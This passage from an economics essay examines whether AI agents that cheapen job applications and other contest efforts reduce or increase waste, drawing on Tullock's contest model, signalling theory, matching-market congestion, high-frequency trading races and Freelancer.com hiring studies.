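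Krier suggests ways to deal with residents who demand an absurd price before they let a building go ahead. Each could privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into one offer for the whole group. People who claim their property is worth a fortune could also have to pay tax on that amount. But these proposals rely on a neighbourhood having a fixed number of owners with something to tax. They would not carry over easily to hiring, because anyone can apply for a job. If applicants paid outsiders to stay away, more outsiders would turn up to collect the money.

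Agreements are more promising when there are few rivals and nobody else can join. Two companies in a lawsuit could let their agents agree to demand fewer documents from each other, and a judge could enforce the agreement.

### When holding back is collusion

An agreement among rivals can also harm whoever is awarding the prize. Suppose two bidders value a painting at $100 and $90. If they compete, the price rises to about $90. If one agrees to stay out, the other can buy the painting for its starting price of $10. The agreement saves almost no effort and shifts about $80 from the seller to the bidders. In the United States, such an agreement is bid rigging, a crime under the Sherman Act, and having software negotiate it is unlikely to be a defence.

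Conditional promises can have a similar effect without any secret meeting. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research showing that when all sellers promise to match competitors' prices, each does best by charging the monopoly price. Job applicants who agree to send only short letters probably face less legal risk because they aren't fixing a price, but freelancers whose agents agree on a minimum fee come much closer to doing so.

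Even an agreement that makes every applicant better off can lead to worse selection. In the college example, Ben's application to North did not get him in, but it kept Ana and Cleo from getting their first choices. If he had left North off his list, he would still have gone to West, while Ana would have gone to North and Cleo to East. The agents could work this out and arrange for Ana and Cleo to pay Ben to leave North off, so that all three applicants gain. But North and East would each get the applicant they ranked last instead of the one they ranked first.

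## The case that the rules of the contest decide how much is wasted

When rivals cannot agree to hold back, whoever awards the prize can still change the rules. Economists who design markets study such rules for auctions, school admissions and stock exchanges. Many of them think waste depends more on the rules than on how clever the contestants' agents are. Under deferred acceptance, for example, Ana gained nothing from an agent that guessed well where to apply, though the applicants and the places stayed the same.

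*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a market with computer programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured almost as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Aldridge concludes that the market's rules account for most of this result, and that rules will matter even more when the traders are software. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, though, while agents running the same model may all make the same mistake.

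### Why cheaper effort may save nothing

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a model of contests that works like a raffle. Each rival's chance of winning is that rival's share of all the effort. Suppose N equal rivals want a prize worth V, and a unit of effort costs c. A rival who puts in x units when everyone together puts in X can expect

V × x/X − c × x.

The rival keeps adding effort until one more unit is worth only what it costs. One more unit raises the chance of winning by (X − x)/X². Because the rivals are equal, X is N times x, and the condition becomes V(N − 1)/(N²x) = c. Multiplying both sides by x gives what each rival spends:

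c × x = V(N − 1)/N².

With a $100 prize and four contestants, each spends $18.75 and together they spend $75, so the waste ratio is 75 percent. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $25 on average, which leaves an average gain of $6.25 after spending.

The rivals' total spending does not depend on the cost of effort. If a unit costs $1, each rival buys 18.75 units, at which point another unit would add about one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth $1. If agents halve the cost, another unit is worth more than it costs, so everyone buys more until each has 37.5 units and another would add only half a point. The rivals put in twice the effort, but together they still spend $75 and their chances are the same as before.

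This contradicts the earlier calculation, in which agents cut the cost of 200 job applications from $12,000 to $100. That calculation assumed that people would use agents to do the same work as before, whereas in Tullock's model they put the savings into more work. Which is closer to the truth depends partly on whether there is more work worth doing. Suppose the employer reads only one page from each applicant, and nobody can usefully put more than 100 units of effort into a page. At $1 a unit, the limit makes no difference, because each of the four rivals wants fewer than 100 units. At 10 cents a unit, each would like to buy 187.5 units but stops at 100, so they spend $40 in total. At one cent a unit, they spend $4. Without the limit, they would spend $75 at all three prices, so any savings come from the limit.

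Tullock's basic model also leaves out tiredness. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the formula for contests in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, the waste ratio halves, and the four rivals spend $37.50. People writing letters by hand are probably in a similar position, since the tenth letter of the evening is harder than the first. Software doesn't get tired, so using agents could by itself raise waste, though this is only an inference.

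### What it costs to prove you are better

The rivals in Tullock's model are identical, so it makes no difference who wins. Frankel and Kartik study the case in which candidates differ and their effort shows who is better. They ask what fraction of the reward a candidate uses up proving she deserves it.

Call a candidate's quality θ. Their main formula rests on two assumptions about how quality matters:

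- The reward for being seen as quality θ is s × θ^β. The stakes are s, and β is how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality. When β is 1, a candidate who seems twice as good gets twice as much. When β is 2, she gets four times as much.
- An amount of work D costs a candidate of quality θ the sum D/θ^σ. The number σ is how much cheaper the work is for better candidates. When σ is 1, someone twice as good pays half as much for the same work.

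In a separating outcome, employers can read quality from the amount of work, and no candidate gains by doing the amount expected of somebody else. That condition fixes how much work each candidate must do. A candidate who passed for slightly better would gain a reward that rises at the rate sβθ^(β−1). To make this not worth her while, the extra work has to cost her exactly as much. Each unit costs her 1/θ^σ, so the required work must rise with quality at the rate sβθ^(β+σ−1). The worst candidate does nothing, because she has nothing to prove. Adding up from there, a candidate of quality θ must do

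D = s × β/(β+σ) × θ^(β+σ).

Dividing by θ^σ gives the burden of the work on her, which equals β/(β+σ) of her reward sθ^β. So the waste ratio is β/(β+σ) for every candidate.

Here are three candidates from the full range, with s at $100 and both β and σ at 1.

| Quality | Reward | Work required | Cost per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 50 units | $1.00 | $50 |
| 2 | $200 | 200 units | $0.50 | $100 |
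| 3 | $300 | 450 units | $0.33 | $150 |

All three candidates spend half their reward. The candidate of quality 2 could do 450 units and pass for quality 3, but she would pay $225 for a $300 reward and keep $75. She keeps $100 if she does the 200 units that match her quality.

Suppose an agent halves the cost of work for everyone. At the old standards, the candidate of quality 2 could pass for quality 3 by spending $112.50, and it would be worth it. Employers would soon learn that 450 units no longer showed that a candidate was of quality 3. The standards would settle at 100, 400 and 900 units, and the candidates would again spend $50, $100 and $150. Making signals cheaper by the same proportion for everyone changes only the amount of work. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the waste ratio either, because spending doubles too. Frankel and Kartik apply this to proposals to make college entrance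 exams easier or harder, neither of which need reduce the share of the reward that students use up in competing.

The waste ratio depends on σ, which measures how much easier signalling is for better candidates. With β at 1, the ratio is 67 percent when σ is 0.5, 50 percent when σ is 1, and 33 percent when σ is 2. Frankel and Kartik recommend exams that give able students a bigger advantage, since these would increase σ.

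Their examples are about exams and admissions, so applying the formula to AI agents is an inference. If agents help weak candidates more than strong ones, σ falls and a larger share of the reward is wasted, even though every candidate finds the work easier. There is some reason to expect this, because *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) cites research on customer support in which AI made novices much more productive but helped the best staff much less. If agents instead helped skilled users more, σ would rise and a smaller share would be wasted.

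More competition also raises waste. Suppose N candidates compete for one prize, which goes to whoever seems best. If their qualities are spread evenly over the range and σ is 1, the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N, which is exactly Tullock's figure: 50 percent with two candidates, 75 percent with four and 99.5 percent with 200. If σ is 0.5, four candidates waste 86 percent. Adding prizes reduces the waste. This suggests that agents can do the most harm in small contests. When σ is 1, going from two candidates to four adds 25 points, while going from 25 to 200 adds less than four because 25 candidates already waste 96 percent.

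The 200 applicants who together spent $12,000 worth of time on one job fit the model well enough, if the job was worth about $12,000 more to the winner than the next-best option. In that case, the model predicts that cheap agents would not save them the $12,000, because they would spend it on better agents, interview coaching or whatever else still improved their chances.

One limit of the formula is that it needs multiplicative costs, meaning that quality changes everyone's costs by the same factor however much work they do. A $20 subscription doesn't fit, since it costs a strong candidate as much as a weak one. Frankel and Kartik work through two exceptions. In the first, quality matters less as the work increases, and the waste ratio climbs from 50 percent towards 100 as the stakes rise. In the second, quality matters more, and the ratio falls towards a third. An application in which the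 candidate writes the first draft and the agent writes twenty more looks closer to the first case, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The ratio also counts only the candidates' work. When the required work doubles from 450 units to 900, somebody at the firm has twice as much to read, and the ratio leaves that out. It also leaves out any benefit from the work itself, such as what a student learns while studying for an exam. Most importantly, the formula holds only while signals still separate good candidates from bad ones.

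### When the work stops showing who is better

As σ approaches zero, the waste ratio approaches 100 percent. At zero, the work is equally hard for everyone and so can't reveal anything, as Spence showed. A signal that AI gradually weakens could therefore become more and more wasteful until it stops working. Employers would then ignore it and candidates would have no reason to put much into it, so waste would fall, but selection would get worse.

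Qiu and colleagues model how this might happen. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which yields more for people with expertise, and mechanical work, which yields the same for everyone and becomes more productive with AI. Judges see only the overall result, which also depends on luck.

Suppose an hour of creative work adds six points to an expert's result and three to a novice's. If an hour of mechanical work adds one point, both do creative work and the expert does better for the same effort. If AI raises the mechanical figure to four points, the novice switches to mechanical work and the expert doesn't. The expert still comes out ahead, but weak contestants' results no longer reflect differences in their skill. If the figure rises to ten, both switch, and their results no longer depend on expertise. Qiu and colleagues prove that their fuller model has the same three stages.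 They also find that people can raise the level of AI capability at which the third stage begins by becoming more skilled, perhaps with AI as a teacher, or lower it by letting their skills decay.

Contestants keep working even when no one can tell from the results who is better. In the model, they all produce results of the same expected quality and luck picks the winner, but anyone who does a little more still improves their odds, much as in Tullock's raffle. This may be the worst outcome available, because the effort is wasted and the selection is useless. An employer who ignored the results and drew lots among qualified applicants would at least save everyone the work.

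The evidence for the model comes from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Qiu and colleagues had a language model sort the techniques in nearly 1,500 contestants' programs into creative and mechanical. Contestants whom Kaggle ranked as expert coders did 1.5 to 2 times as much creative work as the others and about the same amount of mechanical work. Their scores were about 4 percent higher. But the competitions ran from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the evidence supports only the part of the theory about weak AI. Kaggle's rankings are also an imperfect measure of ability, because they depend on how many people liked a coder's shared programs.

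Qiu and colleagues recommend testing people on tasks that are hard to automate. They mention a Google trial in which job candidates repair broken software with an AI assistant and interviewers judge how well the candidates direct and check the assistant. Such tests work only while people remain better than AI at those tasks, and Qiu and colleagues assume in their model that they do.

They also recommend larger rewards for the top places, since these draw out more creative effort. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, however, steeper rewards raise both β and the waste ratio. The disagreement is about what the effort is worth. A firm running a contest to get a better algorithm wants the extra creative work, whereas most of the letters from 199 unsuccessful applicants are of no use to anybody.

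### Whether losing the signal is so bad

Signals can take more resources to produce than they add in value, as Perri found, so people may be better off without them. Frankel and Kartik compare outcomes with and without signals in a labour market where firms invest more in workers they believe to be better. Because firms compete for workers, the workers receive the whole benefit of better information.

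Suppose a firm that knows a worker's quality, θ, can earn θ² thousand dollars from employing her, so β is 2. About 90 percent of workers have quality 1 and 10 percent have quality 11, so the average quality is 2. If firms can't tell workers apart, they treat everyone as average and earn $4,000 from each. If they can, they earn an average of $13,000 per worker. With σ at 2, signalling uses up half of that. The remaining $6,500 is still more than $4,000, so the signals are worth having.

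Now suppose that half the workers have quality 1 and the other half quality 3. The average is again 2, but telling them apart raises the average value only from $4,000 to $5,000, and signalling uses up $2,500, so everyone together would be better off without the signals. When β is 2, signalling is worth its cost if the standard deviation of quality, divided by the average, is greater than the square root of 2/σ.

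If AI reduces σ from 2 to 0.5 in the earlier market with a few workers of quality 11, signalling uses up 80 percent of the $13,000. The remaining $2,600 is less than the $4,000 that workers would be worth if nobody signalled. In this example, AI makes signalling more wasteful before it destroys the signal, so the final collapse is an improvement. Even after the collapse, the few excellent workers are worse off than they were before AI, and the economy loses what firms would have earned by investing in them. Economists have begun to estimate losses like these from hiring data.

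### Two kinds of overcrowding

None of these models includes the cost of reading applications, which is central to *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021). In that model, each application has a cost for the applicant, who doesn't know whether it will succeed. Employers also incur a cost for each applicant they examine, and some of those applicants turn out to be unsuitable or to have already taken another job. An employer keeps examining applicants until a suitable one accepts or the employer gives up.

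Arnosti and colleagues call a market application-limited when there are more applicants than jobs and reading applications costs firms fairly little. Applicants do badly in such a market. Suppose 200 people are after 100 jobs, each worth $100 to them, and an application costs $1. Under the model's formulas, each person sends about 35 applications. Half of them get jobs however many applications everyone sends, so each person spends about $35 for an expected gain of $50. If agents cut the cost of an application to 10 cents, each person sends about 350 and still spends $35. The average firm then receives about 700 applications instead of about 70, and most of them go unread.

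With nearly two applicants for each job, applicants keep at most about a third of what they could have gained if applying were free and they had no need to compete. With five for each job, they keep at most 11 percent. These bounds hold however easy it becomes to apply. So Tullock's result also holds in a market with many firms where applicants don't compete on quality, because they waste the savings on sending more applications.

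A shortage of applicants produces a different problem. Suppose 80 people face 100 vacancies and can apply everywhere for almost nothing. Nearly everyone finds a job, but firms keep making offers to people who have just accepted another job. If examining an applicant costs a firm $10, half of applicants are suitable and a hire is worth $100, the firm breaks even when only one in five suitable applicants is still available, because it then spends $100 examining an average of ten people for each hire. Arnosti and colleagues call this market screening-limited. Employers there gain nothing from hiring on average, and some stop reading applications at all, which leaves applicants competing over the firms that still do.

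In a market with fewer applicants than jobs, this second problem always arises once applying is easy enough, however hard it is to examine applicants. Making it easier for employers to read applications has the opposite effect. Agents could make both applying and reading easier, so a lot depends on whether they speed up employers' reading as much as applicants' writing, and on whether employers can check that an applicant is still available before making an offer. If each applicant's agent withdrew the other applications as soon as one succeeded, much of the employers' wasted effort would disappear. The model doesn't include such withdrawals, and an applicant with an offer gains little by withdrawing the rest.

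Arnosti and colleagues find that limiting the number of applications per person helps both sides when overcrowding mainly hurts employers, and greatly helps applicants when jobs are scarce. Charging for applications helps employers as much as a limit does but makes applicants worse off, unless the fees go back to them. The model treats all suitable applicants as equally good and leaves out bargaining over pay, so it can measure overcrowding but can't show whether the best person gets the job.

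### The race for speed in stock trading

Stock trading is the clearest example of a race that one rule created and another could stop. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell shares at $10.00, and news from another market makes them worth $10.02. The firm tries to withdraw the offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price. Whichever message arrives first wins, often by a few millionths of a second.

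Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm that stays slow loses money to faster rivals. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) mentions a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 among traders' investments. Money spent on a cable that saves a few thousandths of a second is almost entirely wasted, since investors gain almost nothing from a price that moves that much sooner.

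Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the rule that exchanges handle orders one by one. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them together in an auction with a single price. Arriving first within that time brings no advantage. In the example, the selling firm would usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it were too slow, the buyers would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards $10.02, so the seller would get the two cents and nobody would need a cable.

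Later measurements showed that the race is large. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts and so show who lost each race. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. Traders raced about once a minute in the shares of each FTSE 100 company, and the typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

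Each race was worth very little, about half the smallest step by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 50 cents on every $10,000 traded, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They calculate that a market design without races would reduce their measure of what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 percent. The $5 billion is mostly a transfer from investors to fast traders. The waste is what the traders spend to win it. The study doesn't measure that spending, but Tullock's model gives reason to think it could be a large part of the $5 billion.

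There are signs of something similar elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of a few millionths of a second between trades on the Chicago futures exchange CME. Its public data leave out failed attempts, so the gaps could come from races, from traders reacting to the previous trade or from how the exchange handles orders.

Auctions at intervals also delay the effect of news on prices, because no trade can take place between them. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used such auctions until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Aldridge cites research that found easier trading and more accurate prices afterwards for small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in the smaller ones lost more money. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and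 that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed traders and benefits from continuous trading. Other researchers found that trading costs jumped on the day of the switch, as Budish and colleagues would predict. But the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere at the time, so any comparison of before and after is doubtful. Taiwan's auctions were also a poor test of Budish and colleagues' proposal because they were five seconds apart, 50 times the suggested interval.

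Aldridge ranks auctions below both ordinary exchanges and dark pools, which hide orders until they have traded. She discloses that she is affiliated with a company developing a dark pool.

The idea carries over to personal agents quite easily. An employer who reads applications as they come in gives agents a reason to apply within seconds. Even before such agents were common, *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* (Horton and Vasserman) found that applications on one large online labour market most often arrived about half an hour after the job appeared. Reading all applications together after a closing date removes the reward for speed with almost no downside, because filling a vacancy, unlike trading a share, can usually wait a week. It does nothing about the race to write a better letter, though. To address that, an employer would have to change what counts as winning, for example by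 setting a page limit.

Those who write the rules may also prefer the race. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections to traders. A job site that charges for prominence has little to gain from a rule that makes prominence worthless.

### Where the three views disagree

People who expect escalation, people who expect savings and people who put the rules first disagree mainly about four things.

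| | Agents will escalate contests | Agents will save effort | The rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does total spending fall? | No, because everyone has to match their rivals | Yes, once cheap agents are nearly as good as expensive ones | Only if the rules stop people from putting the savings into more effort |
| Does selection survive? | It gets worse as applications become alike | It improves, because agents search widely and know what people want | Only where the task is still easier for better candidates |
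| Who bears the cost? | Those who read applications, and those who can't afford a good agent | Hardly anyone, if agents are loyal to their users | Applicants when jobs are scarce, and employers when applicants are |
| Can rules bind agents? | Agents help people get round them | Agents can bind each other with code and contracts | Yes, where everyone must go through one gate |

The dispute over spending is about what people do with the time they save. A drop in the time and money each application takes is not evidence for either side, because in both Tullock's model and the application-limited market, total spending stays the same when this happens. The useful measure is the total time and money all applicants spend per job filled. Even careful measurement might not settle the dispute quickly, because people need time to discover that their rivals have caught up.

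The dispute about selection depends on whether better candidates still find the work easier. Even if letters look alike, employers may still be able to tell people apart in other ways, such as interviews. The question is whether employers still hire people as good as before, and whether finding them takes more work.

Who bears the cost depends on the balance between applicants and employers, so evidence from a crowded market for graduate jobs is a poor guide to nursing, where employers struggle to hire. It also depends on who owns the agents. A rule that saves applicants money could still leave them worse off if the employer takes advantage of the savings to demand something else from them.

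Whether anyone can enforce the rules on agents may matter most, because the rules in these models work only if people obey them. An exchange can enforce an auction because every order has to pass through its computers and it knows its members. An employer knows much less about who is applying. A limit of five applications per person fails if someone can open a second account, and a page limit doesn't limit the hours an agent spends perfecting the page.

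Aldridge points out that developers have agreed on standards for connecting agents to other software, letting them pay and giving them an identity, but there is not yet a standard for deciding who gets something that many agents want. The identity standard, a draft called ERC-8004, lists each agent in a public register with feedback from its clients. That could help to enforce a limit on each agent, but enforcing a limit on each person requires knowing which agents belong to the same person.

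## What cheap applications have done to hiring

Hiring is a good place to test these disagreements because online job platforms record who applied, how long they took and who got the job. Those records show that written applications have become much less useful to employers. They are less clear about how much time applicants now waste and whether employers make worse hires.

### How many more applications

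In January 2026 LinkedIn reported that the number of American applicants per open role had doubled since spring 2022, according to HR Dive. LinkedIn's CEO, Dan Shapero, said job seekers were sending 30 percent more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

Companies that sell recruiting software give more dramatic figures. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites Ashby's count of about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Another vendor, Workday, reports that the median filled job attracted 69 applicants in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier, as cited in *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks. All these companies benefit if employers or applicants feel overwhelmed.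 The gap between 291 and 69 also shows how much the figures depend on method. A few very popular jobs can raise an average a lot without moving the median, and Ashby and Workday have different customers.

AI is only one possible cause of the rise. Spring 2022 was near the peak of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, so almost any later count looks high by comparison. Burleigh reports that by August 2026 American employers had 7.08 million openings, a five-month low, and monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years outside the pandemic. If 100 people each send ten applications for 50 jobs, each job gets 20. If openings then fall to 30, each job gets about 33, even though nobody is sending more applications.

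Other countries fit this explanation. Applicants per role in Australia rose 1.9 times from early 2022, which People Matters' *Australian recruiters struggle as talent shortage deepens despite applicant surge* attributes to layoffs and cautious hiring, without mentioning AI as a cause. In Britain the number more than doubled. City AM's *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze* blames the slowing economy as well as AI, and says the job market deteriorated more there than in the United States, France or Germany. People in all four countries can buy the same AI tools, so the difference is probably due more to their economies than to AI.

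AI can also reduce applications. LinkedIn has a tool that tells job seekers how well their skills fit a vacancy. The company says the tool cut applications to poorly matched jobs by 10 percent among its paying American members (Fortune China, 2026). LinkedIn sells those memberships, so this figure deserves the same caution as the others.

The national figures therefore show that employers have more applications to read, but not how much of the increase is due to AI. Records from a single platform can come closer to measuring AI's contribution.

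### What employers used to pay for a tailored letter

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, like a cover letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, each with a budget of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a button that writes the whole proposal.

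To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five asked whether the proposal responded to the particular job, for instance whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was. These counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The other four covered general qualities, such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

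They then estimated how much employers valued tailoring relative to price. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, a large discount when the average winning bid was $113. Employers were willing to pay for the five job-specific qualities, but the four general ones made no detectable difference.

The employers had good reason to care. Workers who spent longer on an application generally wrote a more tailored one, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same person. They were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average, but that effort revealed who had read the advertisement and thought about it, making it a small-scale example of Spence's costly signal.

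| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at, per job | 12 | 17 |
| Average minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |

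The later figures in the last three rows cover jobs posted from late March 2024, when employers had had a year to get used to the new button.

Proposals became more tailored, and employers gave tailoring less weight. Proposals written with the platform's button scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, a level few workers had reached by hand. Three extra points raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 percent before the button was introduced, but by only about 10 percent afterward. A high score also no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer to write scored slightly lower.

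Recruiters often complain that applications now look alike, and Shapero described "a sea of applicants" who look similar. On Freelancer.com, however, scores for how well cover letters were tailored became more spread out, because some applicants used AI and others didn't. Employers could still see that one letter was more tailored than another, but they could no longer learn anything about the writer from the difference. In economic terms this is pooling, even though the letters differ.

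### Where the extra applications came from

Applications per job more than doubled, mostly because more people applied. The average worker sent only about a quarter more applications. There were 2.8 workers for every job before ChatGPT and 4.9 afterwards. AI may have attracted some of the new applicants by making it easier to write in English, but they may also have come because work was scarce elsewhere. The platform limits how many bids each member can make in a month, so its data can't show how people would behave if they could send unlimited applications.

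From the table, we can roughly estimate the total time all applicants spend per job, a measure that would help settle whether agents save effort. Before ChatGPT, 28.9 applications per job at 1.47 minutes each came to about 42 minutes. Later, 62.7 applications at 1.08 minutes each came to about 68 minutes. Each application took a quarter less time, yet the applicants for a job together spent about 60 percent more. The share of jobs that employers filled fell by only 3 percent.

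People who expect escalation would predict this. But the calculation is crude, since the platform had usable timings for only 60 percent of the earlier applications and 76 percent of the later ones. The increase also came mainly from newcomers, not from people applying more. And the amounts are small. At $15 an hour, applicants' time per job rose from about $11 to $17, for work that paid about $110. Tullock's raffle would predict far more waste with so many rivals, although the prize in his raffle would be less than $110, because it is what the winner gains after the cost of doing the job.

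Employers did more work too. They looked at about 17 applications per job instead of 12, but that was about 27 percent of the total instead of 41 percent, so a good application was more likely to go unread.

### A market without signals

These findings don't measure how much worse hiring became, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a model of the platform as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker in the model has an ability, which employers can't see, and a cost, which is the least pay that would make the job worthwhile. More able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability and cost from the worker's asking price and time spent applying.

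By these estimates, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability. But a worker's country, past ratings and speed in applying explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so the proposal was employers' best guide to ability.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market as if proposals took no effort to write. Anyone can send a perfect proposal, so employers learn nothing from it and choose by price and by what they can see on a worker's profile. Workers in the top fifth for ability are hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers with high costs lose most. Their chances of being hired fall by 24 percent because they can no longer show that they are worth the higher price. Workers with low ability and high costs gain most. Their chances rise by 39 percent, though from a low base.

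Total surplus, however, falls by only about 1 percent. Total surplus is the value of the finished work to employers, minus what it costs workers to do it and to apply for it. Suppose Ana's work on a job is worth $200 to the employer and costs her $110 in time, and she bids $130. Ben's work is worth $170 and costs him $85, and he bids $100. Hiring Ana creates $90 of surplus and hiring Ben creates $85. If the employer can't tell them apart and takes the lower bid, the better worker always loses, but total surplus is only $5 lower. The employer keeps $70 either way.

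Similarly, in the simulation, less able workers tend to have lower costs, so lower prices partly make up for the quality employers lose. Average pay falls 5 percent, which leaves employers slightly better off and workers 4 percent worse off, even after counting the time workers save on writing. Employers also fill nearly as many jobs as before. A small change in total surplus can therefore hide a large change in who gets the work, and people who have spent years becoming good at that work have reason to care who gets it.

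The 1 percent figure would probably be larger in markets where a bad hire does more damage than a badly built web page, or where pay can't fall to match a worker's quality. It also leaves out the increase in applications and the extra reading this creates for employers, because the simulated market has as many applicants as the real one had before ChatGPT.

The simulation describes a market that has never existed. Galdin and Silbert used only data from before ChatGPT, to separate the loss of signals from everything else AI changes, including how well people do the work. The real market hasn't lost its signals as completely, since employers in 2024 still valued a better-tailored proposal as much as a $15 discount. Some observed changes resemble the simulated ones. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, about the same drop as in the simulation, but the number of applicants per job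 also doubled, which could have lowered prices without any loss of information. The share of jobs that workers completed fell by only 1 percent. Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' abilities from how they bid and how long they took, and nobody has measured those abilities independently.

### How employers adjusted

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies more than 5 million applications for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs, made on the same platform over eight months of 2023. It measures tailoring more simply, by how many important words a letter shares with the advertisement. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the AI button, so the paper compares them with the other workers before and after the button appeared.

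Using the button made letters much more tailored, especially for weaker writers. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much from access. This pattern raises the waste ratio in Frankel and Kartik's formula because it shrinks the advantage of better candidates.

Employers noticed quickly, and within a month the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private chat with the employer) had weakened. Over the whole period, it was 52 percent weaker than before. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted letters by about half, and the others by a little over a quarter.

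The benefit of a tailored letter also fell for workers who didn't use the button, by 36 percent, compared with 70 percent for those who did. Some non-users may have used ChatGPT instead, but the rest put in the same effort as before for a smaller reward. This is a positional externality, like the one in Frank's example of suits.

Employers turned to workers' reputations instead, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a callback became 22 percent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, job completion or pay, and suggest that reputation partly made up for the loss.

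That is more reassuring than Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A market can fill the same number of jobs with less suitable people, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation is a poor guide to ability. Cui and colleagues tracked the market for only about five months after the button appeared. Relying on reputation also hurts newcomers, who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applicants who had never won a job on the platform rose from 71 to 84 percent.

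A shift towards reputation would be harder in ordinary hiring, because a school leaver has no ratings from previous customers. Employers may instead rely on things like the name of an applicant's university.

### When AI makes it easier to tell people apart

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested the loss of information in experiments. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged how much expertise each writer had. The researchers knew the writers' actual experience, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes. When writers could use ChatGPT, the pitches got better but the judgements became 4 to 9 percent less accurate. Evaluators' interest in more expensive evidence, such as background checks, also rose by 6 to 9 percent.

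Whether AI makes applicants harder to tell apart depends on whom it helps most. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 8 without AI and a novice's 5. If AI adds one point to the expert's pitch and three to the novice's, they score 9 and 8, and an employer can easily confuse them. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the novice's, they score 11 and 6, and the employer can tell them apart more easily.

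Cowgill and colleagues found that AI helped novices slightly more overall, although the evidence was weak. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, it helped experts significantly more and made the judgements more accurate. A plausible reason is that poor English had been hiding what the experts knew.

The same distinction helps explain a trial that seems to contradict all the evidence so far. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly offered spelling and grammar help to half of 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in June and July 2021. Those offered help were 8 percent more likely to find work, and their employers were just as satisfied, giving them an average rating of 8.84 out of 10, against 8.835 for the others. If good writing had been a signal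 of ability, employers should have been less satisfied with people hired after getting help.

The tool corrected applicants' writing but didn't write for them. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do. This agrees with Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers paid nothing extra for clean English and a professional tone, but did pay for proof that the applicant had thought about the job. AI therefore helps employers judge applicants when it fixes spelling, but removes that proof when it does the thinking for them.

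Dutch experiments with cover letters found less benefit to applicants. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a university newsletter article, describes how economists at Tilburg University gave some job seekers ChatGPT and had recruiters from companies such as Philips and Rabobank judge the letters. AI improved the standard parts, such as the opening and closing, but didn't raise applicants' chances, because recruiters cared more about personal motivation.

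### What a gain for some applicants can show

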